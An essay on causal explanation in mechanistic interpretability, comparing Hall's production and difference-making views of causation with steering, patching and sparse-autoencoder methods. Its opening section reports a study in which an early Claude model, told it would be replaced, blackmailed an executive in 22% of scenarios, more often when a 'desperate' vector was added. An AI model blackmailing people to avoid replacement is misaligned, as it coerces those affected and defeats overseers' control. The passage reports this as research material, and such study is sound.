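# Making a difference without producing: causal explanation of neural network behaviour

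## How a neural network gives an output, and how researchers change it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside neural networks to explain what the networks do. Most of this work now concerns large language models, which extend a text one fragment at a time and are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. To explain an output, researchers often look for something inside the network that is associated with a concept, such as anger or the Golden Gate Bridge. They then strengthen or weaken it and see whether the output changes. If it does, they describe the internal item as a cause of the output, and sometimes as the reason for it.

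*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, identified a pattern of internal numbers for each of 171 emotion words. Each pattern was characteristic of text about that emotion. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes one of the tests. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at an invented company. The emails in its prompt revealed that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Across a set of such scenarios, the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. To test whether the "desperate" pattern was "driving this behavior, or merely correlated with it", the researchers added the pattern to the network's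 internal numbers, and the rate rose. Adding the "calm" pattern lowered it.

But in all of those runs, the computer only multiplied numbers, added them, and applied a few simple functions to the results. Desperation is not one of these operations, so it is unclear in what sense the desperate pattern caused the email. Philosophers distinguish between production and difference-making. One event produces another when it brings it about through a connected process, as when a thrown stone breaks a window. A cause makes a difference when the effect would have been different had the cause been different. The steering experiment is evidence that the pattern makes a difference. The question is whether a feature that makes a difference to a network's output, but perhaps does not produce it, can still explain that output.

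### One run of a language model

Before the network runs, a program splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that has thousands of entries in a large model. The network's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes from the weights and a particular prompt.

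Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that stacks many layers of the same build. Each token position has one running vector that passes up through the layers, and researchers call it the residual stream. A layer contains a set of attention heads and a feed-forward block (often called an MLP). Each computes an update and adds it to the stream. In simplified form, leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer like this, with h for the stream as it enters:

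h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each step adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus all the updates so far. Researchers can therefore describe what a single component contributed, and they can easily add an extra vector from outside the network.

Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes a "query" vector and compares it with a "key" vector at that position and every earlier one. It converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one and uses them to average a third set of vectors, the "values". The head then multiplies this average by another matrix and adds the result to the stream. For example, two heads can work together to continue the prompt A B C A B with C. One head adds to each position some information about the token before it, so the position that holds C also carries information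 about B. At the second B, the query of a head in a later layer matches that information, and the head brings information about C forward, which makes C the likely next token. Barez and colleagues report that this pair, the induction circuit, is sufficient for the behaviour in a two-layer model with no feed-forward blocks, but that the explanation is more complicated in larger models.

A feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple function to each resulting number (the original transformer replaced negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the block's neurons.

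After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function then converts the scores into probabilities. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next token. To write an email of three hundred tokens, the program runs the network three hundred times.

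A researcher with access to the model can therefore record every number involved, but those numbers alone explain little of its behaviour. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, point out that one could write a whole network as a single composite function and still have no real explanation of its behaviour in a particular context. They use the name "Re-description Fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that phrases like "matrix multiplication" or "next-token prediction" settle what mechanisms a model has. The Luo Lab at Stanford, commenting on the emotion study from a neuroscience perspective, remarks that all the components of a language model can be inspected, but the principles of their collective function remain unclear. Researchers want a coarser description, and features are the most popular candidate.

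### Features, and the directions said to carry them

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers study directions instead. A stream vector with several thousand entries is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction is an arrow of length one in that space. To measure how far an activation vector extends along the arrow, researchers multiply the two entry by entry and add up the results. A feature is a property the network is said to represent, such as "this text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge", and researchers usually identify it with a direction. A further hypothesis, superposition, holds that networks represent many more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings,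 and they list counterexamples in which the representation is not a straight direction. They write that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons that respond to several concepts can arise in other ways.

Finding a direction can be quite simple if the researcher already knows which concept she wants. For every emotion word, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write twelve short stories on each of a hundred topics. They averaged the residual-stream activations over the stories for each emotion, starting at the fiftieth token of each story, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text, since these had made the readings less clear. The result is that emotion's vector.

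Sparse autoencoders find directions without a list of concepts drawn up in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a very long list of non-negative numbers f₁, f₂, …, and its decoder tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum of directions, x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant vector. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total size of the f's. The second penalty pushes most of the f's to zero, so each activation is rebuilt from a small number of directions. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method to extract many interpretable directions, or features, from a model with one layer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using autoencoders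 with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt vectors captured at least 65% of the variance in the originals, which may leave up to 35% unexplained. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Barez and colleagues note that retraining from a different random starting point often reproduces fewer than half of the features.

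An autoencoder finds directions but doesn't label them. People or other language models write a label for each direction after examining the passages on which it is most active. For one direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, nearly all of these passages referred to the Golden Gate Bridge. For one day in 2024, Anthropic let the public use a version of the model with that direction turned up. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic described the modification as a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations.

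*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post by a philosopher of cognitive science for interpretability researchers, points out that the field's best-known papers use "feature" both for something inside the network and for something in the world that the network detects. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation (here a vector) and the second its content (here bridges, or desperation). The vector is a list of numbers used in the network's arithmetic. An interpreter says which concept the vector stands for, and could be wrong about this without any change in the vector's effects.

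Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, describe a direction whose effect did not match its label. The passages that most activated this direction in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". With no intervention, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. A strong push along the direction reduced the rate to zero. At a moderate strength, the voice of a contemplative philosopher replaced the disclaimer, though only a minority of those samples were fully coherent. Google's Gemma-2-2B showed a similar but cleaner switch to a collective "we".

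Templeton and colleagues set out to show two things separately for each feature, that the concept is reliably present when the direction is active and that intervening on the direction changes behaviour accordingly. Barez and colleagues build both into their definition, which requires a feature to predict a concept and to be causally relevant to its expression. This has the advantage of excluding directions that merely correlate with a concept. But it also means that a successful intervention shows only that a direction qualifies as a feature, and whether features explain anything still has to be argued.

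### Ablation, patching and steering

Interpretability researchers change activations in three main ways. The first is ablation, in which they remove a component's contribution and measure how much worse the network does at some task. They have to replace the contribution with something, usually zero or the component's average over many inputs. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that ablations with different replacement values are conceptually distinct operations and will pick out different components as important.

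Activation patching takes the replacement from another run. Suppose one prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and another is "The Colosseum is in the city of". The researcher runs the network on the second prompt and stores the output of one component, say a feed-forward block at the landmark's name. She then runs the network on the first prompt and, when the computation reaches that block, substitutes the stored numbers. Everything downstream proceeds as usual. What she measures is typically the gap between two logits, here the scores for "Paris" and "Rome". With M for that measure, the component's effect is

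M(normal run) − M(run with the replacement).

Mueller and colleagues call this quantity the component's indirect effect, because it captures the input's influence on the output through the component. They base it on David Lewis's counterfactual account of causation, so the field's standard measure is a measure of difference-making.

Steering adds a vector to the existing activation. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen write the result as h + c·ŵ, where h is the existing activation, ŵ is the steering direction scaled to length one, and c sets the strength and sign of the addition. They add c·ŵ at every token position, in the prompt and in the text generated so far. Researchers usually measure some property of the resulting text over many samples, such as how often it contains a threat, but they can also make finer measurements, such as comparing logits. Sofroniew and colleagues presented the model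 with pairs drawn from 64 activities and compared the logits for the two options. From the results they computed an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used for chess players. They then steered on the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. For scale, being trusted with something important scored 2,465 without steering, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

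These shifts are sizeable, and so was the push, which was half the average length of the stream vector at each of several layers. A push of that size may put the network in a state that no ordinary prompt would, and how good such evidence is remains a separate question.

### What there is to explain

Someone who asks why the model blackmailed the executive might be asking about one particular email. The answer then has to account for that prompt and the random choices made in that run. The program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to blackmail once and a polite reply the next time. Barez and colleagues call work "query-level" if it traces the computation behind a single input. Most current methods trace the computation behind one specific token, but an email contains hundreds of tokens.

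The question might instead be about a capacity, something the model can do across a range of inputs. Researchers define a capacity by a set of prompts that exercise it. A common example is indirect object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that reproduces the performance, and average their measurements over all the prompts. Averaging removes the noise of individual examples, but the resulting account may be wrong about any particular prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

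The third possibility is a contrastive question, such as why one run ended in blackmail when another didn't. Patching and steering are the most direct ways to answer such a question, because each compares two runs that differ at a place the researcher has chosen. If the rate of blackmail goes up when she adds the desperate vector, the addition explains the rise. This doesn't show that the same direction explains a blackmail email from an ordinary run, where nothing was added.

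Anthropic has some evidence from ordinary runs, in which the "desperate" activation rose as the model's reasoning turned to how little time was left and then to blackmail, and fell when it returned to routine emails. But this evidence is a correlation. To test whether the activation led to a particular threat, one would want to take that run, hold the activation down at the point where it rose, and see whether the threat disappears. The steering results are rates over a suite of scenarios, so they are evidence of how prone the model is to blackmail with and without the vector added, but much weaker evidence of why it wrote any single email.

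## Two relations called causation, producing and making a difference

Since a 1973 paper by David Lewis, many philosophers have tried to define causation with counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. On the simplest definition, an event c is a cause of an event e if both happened, they are wholly distinct, and e would not have happened if c had not. Ned Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* argues that this is the right definition of one relation that people call causation, but that no version of it will fit another relation that they also call causation.

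The definition covers every cause, however unimportant it seems. Lightning, oxygen and dry wood are all causes of a forest fire, although people usually mention only the lightning. The counterfactual also has to be evaluated forward in time. Otherwise, someone could reason that if the window had not broken, the stone must have missed it, and so count the breaking as a cause of the stone's hitting the glass. Hall therefore keeps everything before c as it was, changes the state of the world at the time of c just enough that c doesn't happen, and lets the laws of nature run forward from there to see whether e happens.

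### Causes that make no difference

The definition fails when there is a backup. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, gives a simple example. Assassin poisons Victim's coffee, and Victim drinks it and dies. If Assassin had not done it, Backup would have. Let A, B and D be 1 if Assassin poisons the coffee, Backup poisons it and Victim dies, and 0 otherwise. Then the case comes down to three equations:

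A = 1, B = 1 − A, D = max(A, B)

We replace the first equation with A = 0 to find out what would have happened without Assassin's act. This gives B = 1 and D = 1, so Victim dies anyway. The death doesn't depend on what Assassin did, but Assassin plainly killed Victim. Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it otherwise.

Lewis's followers can handle this example with a chain of dependences. Once Backup has gone home, the death does depend on the poison in the cup, and the poison's presence there depends on Assassin. So they count c as a cause of e whenever such a chain leads from c to e. This relies on a thesis Hall calls Transitivity, that whatever causes one of an event's causes also causes the event.

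Chains don't help with Hall's bottle example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there a split second earlier and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown, or if her rock had vanished at any point on its way. The shattering therefore depends on neither her throw nor any event in her rock's flight.

Suzy's throw arguably makes a difference to the details of the breaking, since without it the bottle would have broken slightly later and in a slightly different way. Hall removes this difference in a variation he credits to the philosopher Steve Yablo. Billy now throws a Smart Rock, which carries a computer and an engine. If Suzy's rock had strayed at all, the Smart Rock would have swooped in and broken the bottle at exactly the same moment and in exactly the same way. Suzy's throw still broke the bottle, though it now makes no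 difference even to the details.

Hall finds two other repairs more natural. The first is to require Locality, the thesis that causes connect to their effects through a series of intermediate causes that is continuous in space and time. Only Suzy's throw is connected to the shattering in this way. The second is to appeal to Intrinsicness, the thesis that the causal structure of a process depends only on its own character and the laws of nature. If Billy had stayed at home, Suzy's throw would have been a cause. Her rock's flight is practically the same when he throws as well, so her throw must be a cause then too.

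All of these repairs give up the claim that an effect must depend on its causes. They keep the converse, which Hall calls Dependence, that counterfactual dependence between wholly distinct events is enough for causation. Hall's main argument is that Dependence is incompatible with the theses used to repair the definition.

### Double prevention

In Hall's second story, Suzy and Billy, now grown up, are fighting in World War III. Suzy is flying a bomber towards a target, and Billy is escorting her in a fighter. An enemy pilot, called Enemy, comes along, and Billy shoots him down hundreds of miles from Suzy, who never notices. She bombs the target as planned. If Billy had not fired, Enemy would have shot her down and there would have been no bombing.

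This is double prevention, in which one event matters only because it stops something that would have stopped the effect. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, so if Dependence is true, the shot is a cause of the bombing. Hall reports that people's intuitions about this vary a lot, so he doesn't rest his case on them. He asks what happens to the other theses if we accept that the shot is a cause.

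Locality fails because nothing travels from Billy's shot to Suzy's plane. If the shot is a cause, it acts across a gap in space and time. Even the classical laws for perfectly elastic collisions would then allow action at a distance, because one collision can prevent a second that would have prevented a third. Some philosophers answer that a chain of absences, such as Enemy's not approaching and not firing, fills the gap. Hall replies that these absences would be located where Enemy would have flown. If Suzy would have swerved when he attacked, the attack might have happened somewhere she never actually went.

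The argument against Intrinsicness adds a detail to the story. When Billy shot him down, Enemy was waiting for radio orders from his base, which would have told him to attack the nearest good target, Suzy. Now suppose the base was going to order him home instead. Billy's shot, the explosion and Suzy's flight can be exactly the same in both versions, but in the second she was never in danger, and the bombing doesn't depend on the shot. So whether the shot is a cause depends on what people at a distant base intended. One could save Intrinsicness by counting their intentions among the causes of the bombing. Hall calls that ridiculous, since their intentions only made the bombing depend on Billy's shot.

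For Transitivity, Hall adds that Enemy's alarm clock woke him that morning in time for his patrol. Without the alarm, Enemy would have been nowhere near Billy and Billy would not have fired, so the shot depends on the alarm. The bombing depends on the shot, so if Dependence and Transitivity are both true, the alarm helped to cause the bombing. But the alarm's only effect on Suzy was to put her in danger, which Billy then removed. In a shorter example, Billy sees Suzy about to throw a rock at a window, runs to stop her, and trips over a root, and the window breaks. The breaking depends on the trip and the trip depends on his running, so by the same reasoning Billy would have helped to break the window by running to stop her.

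Hall's fifth thesis, Omissions, is that things that fail to happen can be causes and effects. If a gardener doesn't water the flowers and they die, many people would say her omission caused their death. Omissions conflicts with the same three theses. Enemy's absence from Suzy's path is as unconnected to her plane as Billy's shot was, and it matters only because of facts about what Enemy would have done. An omission may not even have a definite location. Hall asks whether his failure to be in his office is located at the office or at home, where he is sitting. And if dependence is always enough for causation, the causes of his typing include a meteorite's failure to hit his house and the President's failure to walk in and interrupt him.

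### Hall's diagnosis, and what each relation is for

Hall concludes that all five theses are true, but of two different relations. Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness are true of production, in which one event helps to bring about another. Dependence and Omissions are true of difference-making, which he calls dependence and defines simply as counterfactual dependence. Suzy's throw produces the shattering but makes no difference to whether the bottle shatters, while Billy's shot makes a difference to the bombing without helping to produce it. In most ordinary cases the two relations coincide, as they would if Suzy had thrown alone, and Hall thinks this is why people overlook the distinction.

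Hall uses this distinction to settle an older puzzle from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Heavy rain in April keeps a forest from burning in May, and in June lightning sets it on fire. If it had not rained, there would have been no forest left to burn in June. Bennett thought it absurd to say that the rain caused the fire. On Hall's view, the June fire depends on the rain by double prevention, but the rain didn't help produce it.

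Hall's arguments show that the theses conflict, but not that they fall into exactly these two groups. He grants that our causal talk may be messier than that, and keeps the grouping as a working hypothesis. He also doesn't mind whether we speak of two concepts of causation or two kinds of it, so long as we accept that they need different analyses.

Another objection is that only production counts as causation. Hall concedes that production seems the more central notion, but he doesn't see how omissions could produce anything, and he thinks dependence plays too many of causation's roles to be left out. Suppose you care only about whether your team wins. If you sit out, they will certainly win, and if you play, they will probably lose, because you aren't very good. You could help produce a win only by playing, but you should sit out, because your decision should be based on how the result depends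 on what you do.

Hall finds both relations useful in explanation. If we ask what led up to the window's breaking, the answer is that Suzy threw a rock. If we ask why it broke given that Billy had set out to stop her, the answer is that he tripped, and mentioning the rock would be misleading. "Why did the window break?" can mean either question. Production matters most outside explanation, for example in accounting for what makes an electron the same electron from one moment to the next. The earlier stage has to help produce the later one, and stopping something that would have prevented it isn't enough.

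### What production might be

Production, unlike dependence, has no ready definition. Hall offers one tentatively, and says he is much more confident that the two relations are distinct than that this definition is right. He calls a set of events at one time sufficient for a later event e if e follows from the laws of nature, the occurrence of those events, and the assumption that nothing else happened at that time. The set is minimally sufficient if no smaller part of it is sufficient. Suppose Suzy throws and Billy isn't there. At every moment before the bottle breaks, the only minimally sufficient set contains her rock's motion and background conditions such as the bottle's standing where it does. Hall proposes that in such simple circumstances the members of the set are the producers of the effect. Because this proposal fails in a few cases on its own, he also requires that tracing the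 later producers back in time lead to the same earlier producers.

When Billy throws as well, there are two minimally sufficient sets, and the test gives no answer. Hall looks for a possible situation, under the same laws, where the test does give an answer, and uses it as a blueprint. For Suzy's throw, the blueprint is the situation where Billy doesn't throw. Her throw is a producer there, and the events from her throw to the shattering match what really happened, so her actual throw is a producer too. A blueprint for Billy's throw would have to end with his rock hitting the bottle, which did not happen. Longer chains of production are made of such steps.

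The analysis also gives the result Hall wants for the bombing. If Suzy's flight and the target's presence had been the only things happening when Billy fired, the bombing would still have taken place, since Enemy would not have existed to stop it. Billy's shot is therefore not in the minimally sufficient set. Omissions can't be producers, because the sets contain only events that happened. However, the blueprint never matches the real case perfectly. Billy's rock, for instance, has a tiny gravitational pull on Suzy's. Hall does not say in this paper how close the match must be.

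Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe instead define causation in terms of physics. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, summarises their theory as the view that causal processes are those that possess conserved quantities, such as energy and momentum, whose total stays the same in an isolated system. So a football in flight is a causal process, but a moving shadow isn't. In Salmon's version, a causal process, or a chain of them, must link a cause to its effect. Suzy's rock carried momentum into the glass, while Billy's flew through the space where the bottle had been. The theory therefore identifies Suzy's throw as the cause without relying on what would have happened otherwise.

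But no energy or momentum passed from the gardener to the flowers she failed to water. In another of Hitchcock's examples, vandals steal a stop sign and drivers later collide at the junction, and again no physical process links the thieves to the crash. Dowe calls such cases "quasi-causation". He appeals to what he calls the intuition of difference, our sense that pulling a plant up by its roots is different from failing to water it. Jonathan Schaffer, a philosopher who counts the theft as a genuine cause of the crash, objects that Dowe has applied the name "causation" to the wrong relation. He argues that making a difference is the relation that "paddles, waddles, and quacks like causation", because we use it to predict, explain and plan.

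Hall adds that whether one event counts as producing another depends on the level at which we describe the system. A device might give an output only when it receives two signals, c and d. Described this way, both signals help to produce the output. But inside the device, d might act only as a double preventer, stopping something that would have blocked the output. At this finer level, d doesn't produce the output. Hall thinks both descriptions can be correct. He leaves open what a level is.

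### Whether there is one relation, or two, or many

In the draft paper *Productive Causation*, Yuval Abrams accepts Hall's distinction but argues that only production is causation. Dependence also holds in logic, mathematics and morality, where nobody thinks one thing causes another. On this view, a dependence is causal when it holds because of some productive process. The flowers' death depends on the gardener's omission because a biochemical process was killing them and she didn't interrupt it.

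Abrams also points to an asymmetry. Suppose Suzy turns off the lights at work, not knowing that Billy is still there, and Charlie comes in and stabs Billy, who can't see him coming. We can trace the whole route from Charlie's act to the wound without mentioning Suzy, but Suzy's act matters only because of Charlie's. Countless things also might have prevented the stabbing and didn't, but only one route led to it.

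On this view, dependence still matters for explanation. Abrams holds that every explanation, including a causal one, works by showing that one thing depends on another. The gardener's omission explains the flowers' death without having caused it. Abrams says we blame her and not the Queen of England, who didn't water the flowers either, because the gardener had a duty to. Hall and Abrams agree that something can explain an event without helping to produce it, but they differ over whether it is also a cause. Abrams adds that we can't really understand why the omission explains the death unless we know that some process killed the flowers, though we needn't know which one. However, Abrams lists several theories of production without choosing between them, so the view that causation is production is left with their unsolved problems.

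Mixed cases are a problem for this division. Hall describes one in which a second escort is flying with Suzy and would have shot Enemy down if Billy had not. Billy's shot still doesn't help to produce the bombing, and now the bombing doesn't depend on it either, yet we are inclined to give Billy some credit. In the master's thesis *Unified and Dis-unified Analyses of Causation* (2005), Jason Taylor calls this kind of case preemptive double prevention and argues that it seriously damages Hall's account. Taylor prefers to build on Schaffer's single hybrid definition, which draws on both the process between cause and effect and what would have happened otherwise. Taylor thinks this definition is also inadequate as it stands, but that a modified version gives the right verdict in all the known problem cases.

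Hall suggests that we are holding an extra fact fixed, that the second escort didn't fire. If we then suppose that Billy didn't fire either, Enemy gets through and the bombing fails. This would explain why our judgment changes with the kind of backup. If an impenetrable shield around Suzy's plane replaces the second escort, we are much less inclined to credit Billy, and it is hard to imagine Enemy attacking and the shield not repelling it. Hall isn't sure that the suggestion works.

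If so, it threatens half of his argument. We could also hold fixed that Billy's rock never touched the bottle, and then the bottle would not have shattered without Suzy's throw. Abrams notes that Joseph Halpern and Hitchcock treat such cases this way, and objects that what counts as the cause then depends on which facts we choose to hold fixed. Under this looser kind of dependence, the bottle is no longer a clear example of production without difference-making. The bombing is still an example of difference-making without production, because holding facts fixed doesn't create a physical connection between Billy and Suzy.

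Hitchcock (2003) goes further than Hall and gives up the search for a short list of causal relations. In one of his examples, Captain shouts "fire!" to Assistant, who shoots at Victim. Victim hears the order, ducks and survives. When Hitchcock asked colleagues whether the order caused Victim to survive, many had no clear view and the rest were evenly split. Yet everyone agrees about what would have happened in each alternative and which physical processes took place. Settling the question would not help us understand the survival or judge Captain, so he concludes there is nothing further to find out.

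Hitchcock uses the example of birth control pills to show that there are several kinds of difference-making. The pills can cause blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which carries a higher risk of clots. Among young, healthy women who are likely to become pregnant, the pills lower the overall risk. A woman deciding whether to take them should look at this net effect, while a company trying to make a safer pill should look at the harmful route alone. Neither effect is more truly causal than the other. Hitchcock also lists effects relative to a particular alternative and average effects in a population, so "it makes a difference" is an incomplete claim until we know which difference is meant.

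Hitchcock's 2007 paper explains why the two relations seem different without appealing to physical connections. Suppose Assassin poisons Victim's coffee, and Bodyguard has an antidote but withholds it. Victim's death depends on both of them. Hitchcock gives each variable a default value, the one we expect when nothing intervenes: no poisoning, no antidote, Victim alive. Victim would have lived if Assassin had followed the default, so the poisoning accounts for the death by itself. Bodyguard did follow the default, so something else is needed to explain why Victim died. Hitchcock calls the death's dependence on Bodyguard parasitic, and doesn't decide whether it is real causation. This captures much of what people mean when they say that the poisoner killed Victim and the bodyguard merely let him die. A weakness of the account is that defaults can shift with the level of analysis. In everyday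 thinking people stay alive unless something kills them, but a physiologist might regard death as the default, given how much work a body does to stay alive.

A recent survey, Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, divides the subject differently. Kistler concludes that no existing account fully reduces causation to something else, but that two of them complement each other. Causal models, which are sets of equations like those for the poisoned coffee, describe causation between types of event, and processes account for causation between particular events. Hall's escort story is awkward for this division because Billy's shot and the bombing are both particular events, and the bombing depended on the shot although no process connected them.

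## Whether a mechanism needs activities

The two relations in Hall's examples also matter in biology, where explaining something usually means describing its mechanism. Many philosophers once held that explaining an event means deducing it from laws of nature. That view has trouble distinguishing explanations from predictions, since a falling barometer lets us predict a storm without explaining it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), most of the philosophers who focused on mechanisms instead of laws modelled their account on what working scientists say and do.

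Philosophers who write about mechanisms agree that a mechanism has parts organised so that together they are responsible for some phenomenon, but they disagree about how the parts must be related. Some define mechanisms in terms of production, so each part must act on the next, for example by pushing it or binding to it. Others define them in terms of difference-making, so it is enough that changing one part would make a difference to another.

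### Three definitions

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as entities and activities "organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When a signal passes between two neurons, for example, the first neuron releases molecules that diffuse across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second neuron and change its voltage. The neurons, molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. In a complete description of a mechanism drawn as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and if we can't say which one, our explanation has a gap.

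In 1996 Stuart Glennan defined a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour by the interaction of its parts according to direct causal laws. He also required that the parts be real apart from the mechanism, so that one could in principle remove a part and study it elsewhere. This may be too strict for the short-lived parts of some biochemical mechanisms. Glennan then used mechanisms to explain causation. On his account, except in fundamental physics, one thing causes another when a mechanism connects them, and smaller mechanisms explain the laws that govern that mechanism's parts. Critics call this circular because the definition of a mechanism already mentions causes. In 2002 Glennan replaced the laws with generalisations that relate changes in one part to changes in another and that continue to hold when someone intervenes.

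This brought him closer to James Woodward, who in the same year set out what a good model of a mechanism must do. It must describe organised parts and give, for each part, a generalisation that holds under interventions. We must be able to change each generalisation without changing the others. The model must also let us see how the overall output would vary if we changed a part or its input. A heating system would meet these conditions. For example, we can reset the thermostat so that it turns the boiler on at a lower temperature, without changing how the boiler heats water. Woodward doesn't require us to know what the thermostat does to the boiler, as long as we know how the boiler would respond.

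Only Machamer and colleagues require an activity at every step, and they also require that the mechanism work in the same way at least most of the time. Only Woodward requires that the generalisations be independently changeable, which might exclude an organism whose other organs adjust whenever one of them fails. Only Glennan requires that every cause above fundamental physics have a mechanism beneath it. Many philosophers now start from a weaker definition, also due to Glennan, on which a mechanism consists of entities whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. This definition doesn't require independent changeability or regularity, so a mechanism can work just once. It keeps the word "activities", but a mechanism can be "responsible for" something either by producing it or by being what it is made of.

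### The case for activities

Machamer and colleagues argue that we can't replace talk of activities with talk of things and their properties. For example, we know that aspirin has the capacity to relieve headaches only because we know that it does relieve them. They also think that a list of successive states leaves out how each state brings about the next. They say that what penicillin does causes pneumonia to disappear, not the penicillin itself.

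Machamer, Darden and Craver take from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe the idea that "cause" is a very general word that only becomes meaningful when we replace it with a more specific one, such as scrape, push, carry, burn or knock over. Scientists often use vaguer verbs as placeholders until they discover the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mechanisms calls these "filler terms" and includes "activate" and "cause" among them. "Drive" looks like another in the claim that a "desperate" pattern drives a language model to blackmail.

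In their view, laws and physics don't supply what is missing. Ohm's law describes some of what happens when neurons signal to each other, but they know of no law that describes how proteins bind to DNA. They allow that the exchanges of conserved quantities that Salmon describes may be all there is to some interactions in fundamental physics. But a biologist who knows how a receptor works knows much more than that energy was exchanged.

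Jim Bogen and Machamer developed this into a general view of causation, and Phyllis Illari and Jon Williamson have defended a related one. They look to the sciences to find out which activities there are and what each is like, rather than looking for one relation that all causes share. This approach suits biology well but is harder to apply in a new field, because philosophers have nothing to consult until researchers have settled on verbs for the activities they study.

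### The case against

Stathis Psillos complains that activity theorists don't say anything deeper about what an activity is. They could answer that there is nothing deeper to say, and that Anscombe's point was that pushing and burning have no interesting common core. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) leaves open whether causation has such a core, but notes that general theories of causation now flourish in computer science and statistics as well as philosophy. It would be odd if a general theory of causation could be so useful when causation had no unity at all.

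Psillos also argues that counterfactuals are more basic than mechanisms. To say that two parts interact, rather than merely sit next to each other, we have to say what would have happened to one if the other had been different. But we can often know such a counterfactual without knowing of any mechanism. In "Against Activities", he and Stavros Ioannidis reject the idea that activities are a separate kind of thing in the world. They regard a mechanism as a causal pathway described in the language of some theory, and they think the only causation such a pathway needs is difference-making. On their view, a biologist can still use verbs like "bind" and "release" without committing herself to any metaphysics.

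The aspirin argument doesn't refute this. It shows at most that we learn what aspirin can do by watching what it does, and Psillos and Ioannidis could accept that. Johannes Persson raises the narrower difficulty that activities don't make sense of effects to which many genes contribute, such as a person's height.

### Which properties matter

Woodward objects that identifying the activities in a process doesn't show us which of its features are relevant to its result. Salmon's theory of causal processes has the same problem, which Hitchcock illustrates with a game of pool. A player chalks her cue and strikes the cue ball, which hits the eight ball and sends it into a pocket. The cue leaves blue chalk on the cue ball, and some of it comes off on the eight ball when the balls collide. A continuous physical process runs from the cue to the pocket and transmits both momentum and chalk, but the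 chalk has nothing to do with why the eight ball went in.

Counting only conserved quantities doesn't help much. If the player had been holding the cue ball, it would also carry a little extra heat, which is a form of energy, and the heat doesn't explain the shot either. The momentum seems to differ from the chalk and the heat in that the result depends on it. A clean, cold cue ball would still have sent the eight ball into the pocket, but a much slower one would not.

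Machamer and colleagues partly answer this by saying that entities engage in activities by virtue of particular properties. A neurotransmitter binds to its receptor by virtue of its shape and charge distribution. The cue ball pushes the eight ball by virtue of its momentum and marks it by virtue of the chalk, and the pushing is what sends the eight ball into the pocket. This answer works when we already know which properties go with which activity. Otherwise, we have to vary the properties and see what happens, which means looking for difference-makers.

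Michael Strevens doesn't think that relevance is simply counterfactual dependence. In his theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises in its entry on causal explanation, we start with all the causal influences on an event, as fundamental physics describes them, and write down premises that entail the event in a way that follows those influences. Then we remove or weaken every premise that we can while still entailing the event. If a rock breaks a window, the exact shape of the rock may affect how the glass shatters but not whether it does, so the exact shape drops out if we're only asking why the window broke. Weakening "a rock" to "a rock or a sonic boom" would also entail the breaking, so Strevens has to add a rule that the alternatives must be close neighbours according to physics. Whether or not the rule works, Strevens too needs a second step to pick out what matters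 from everything that had an influence.

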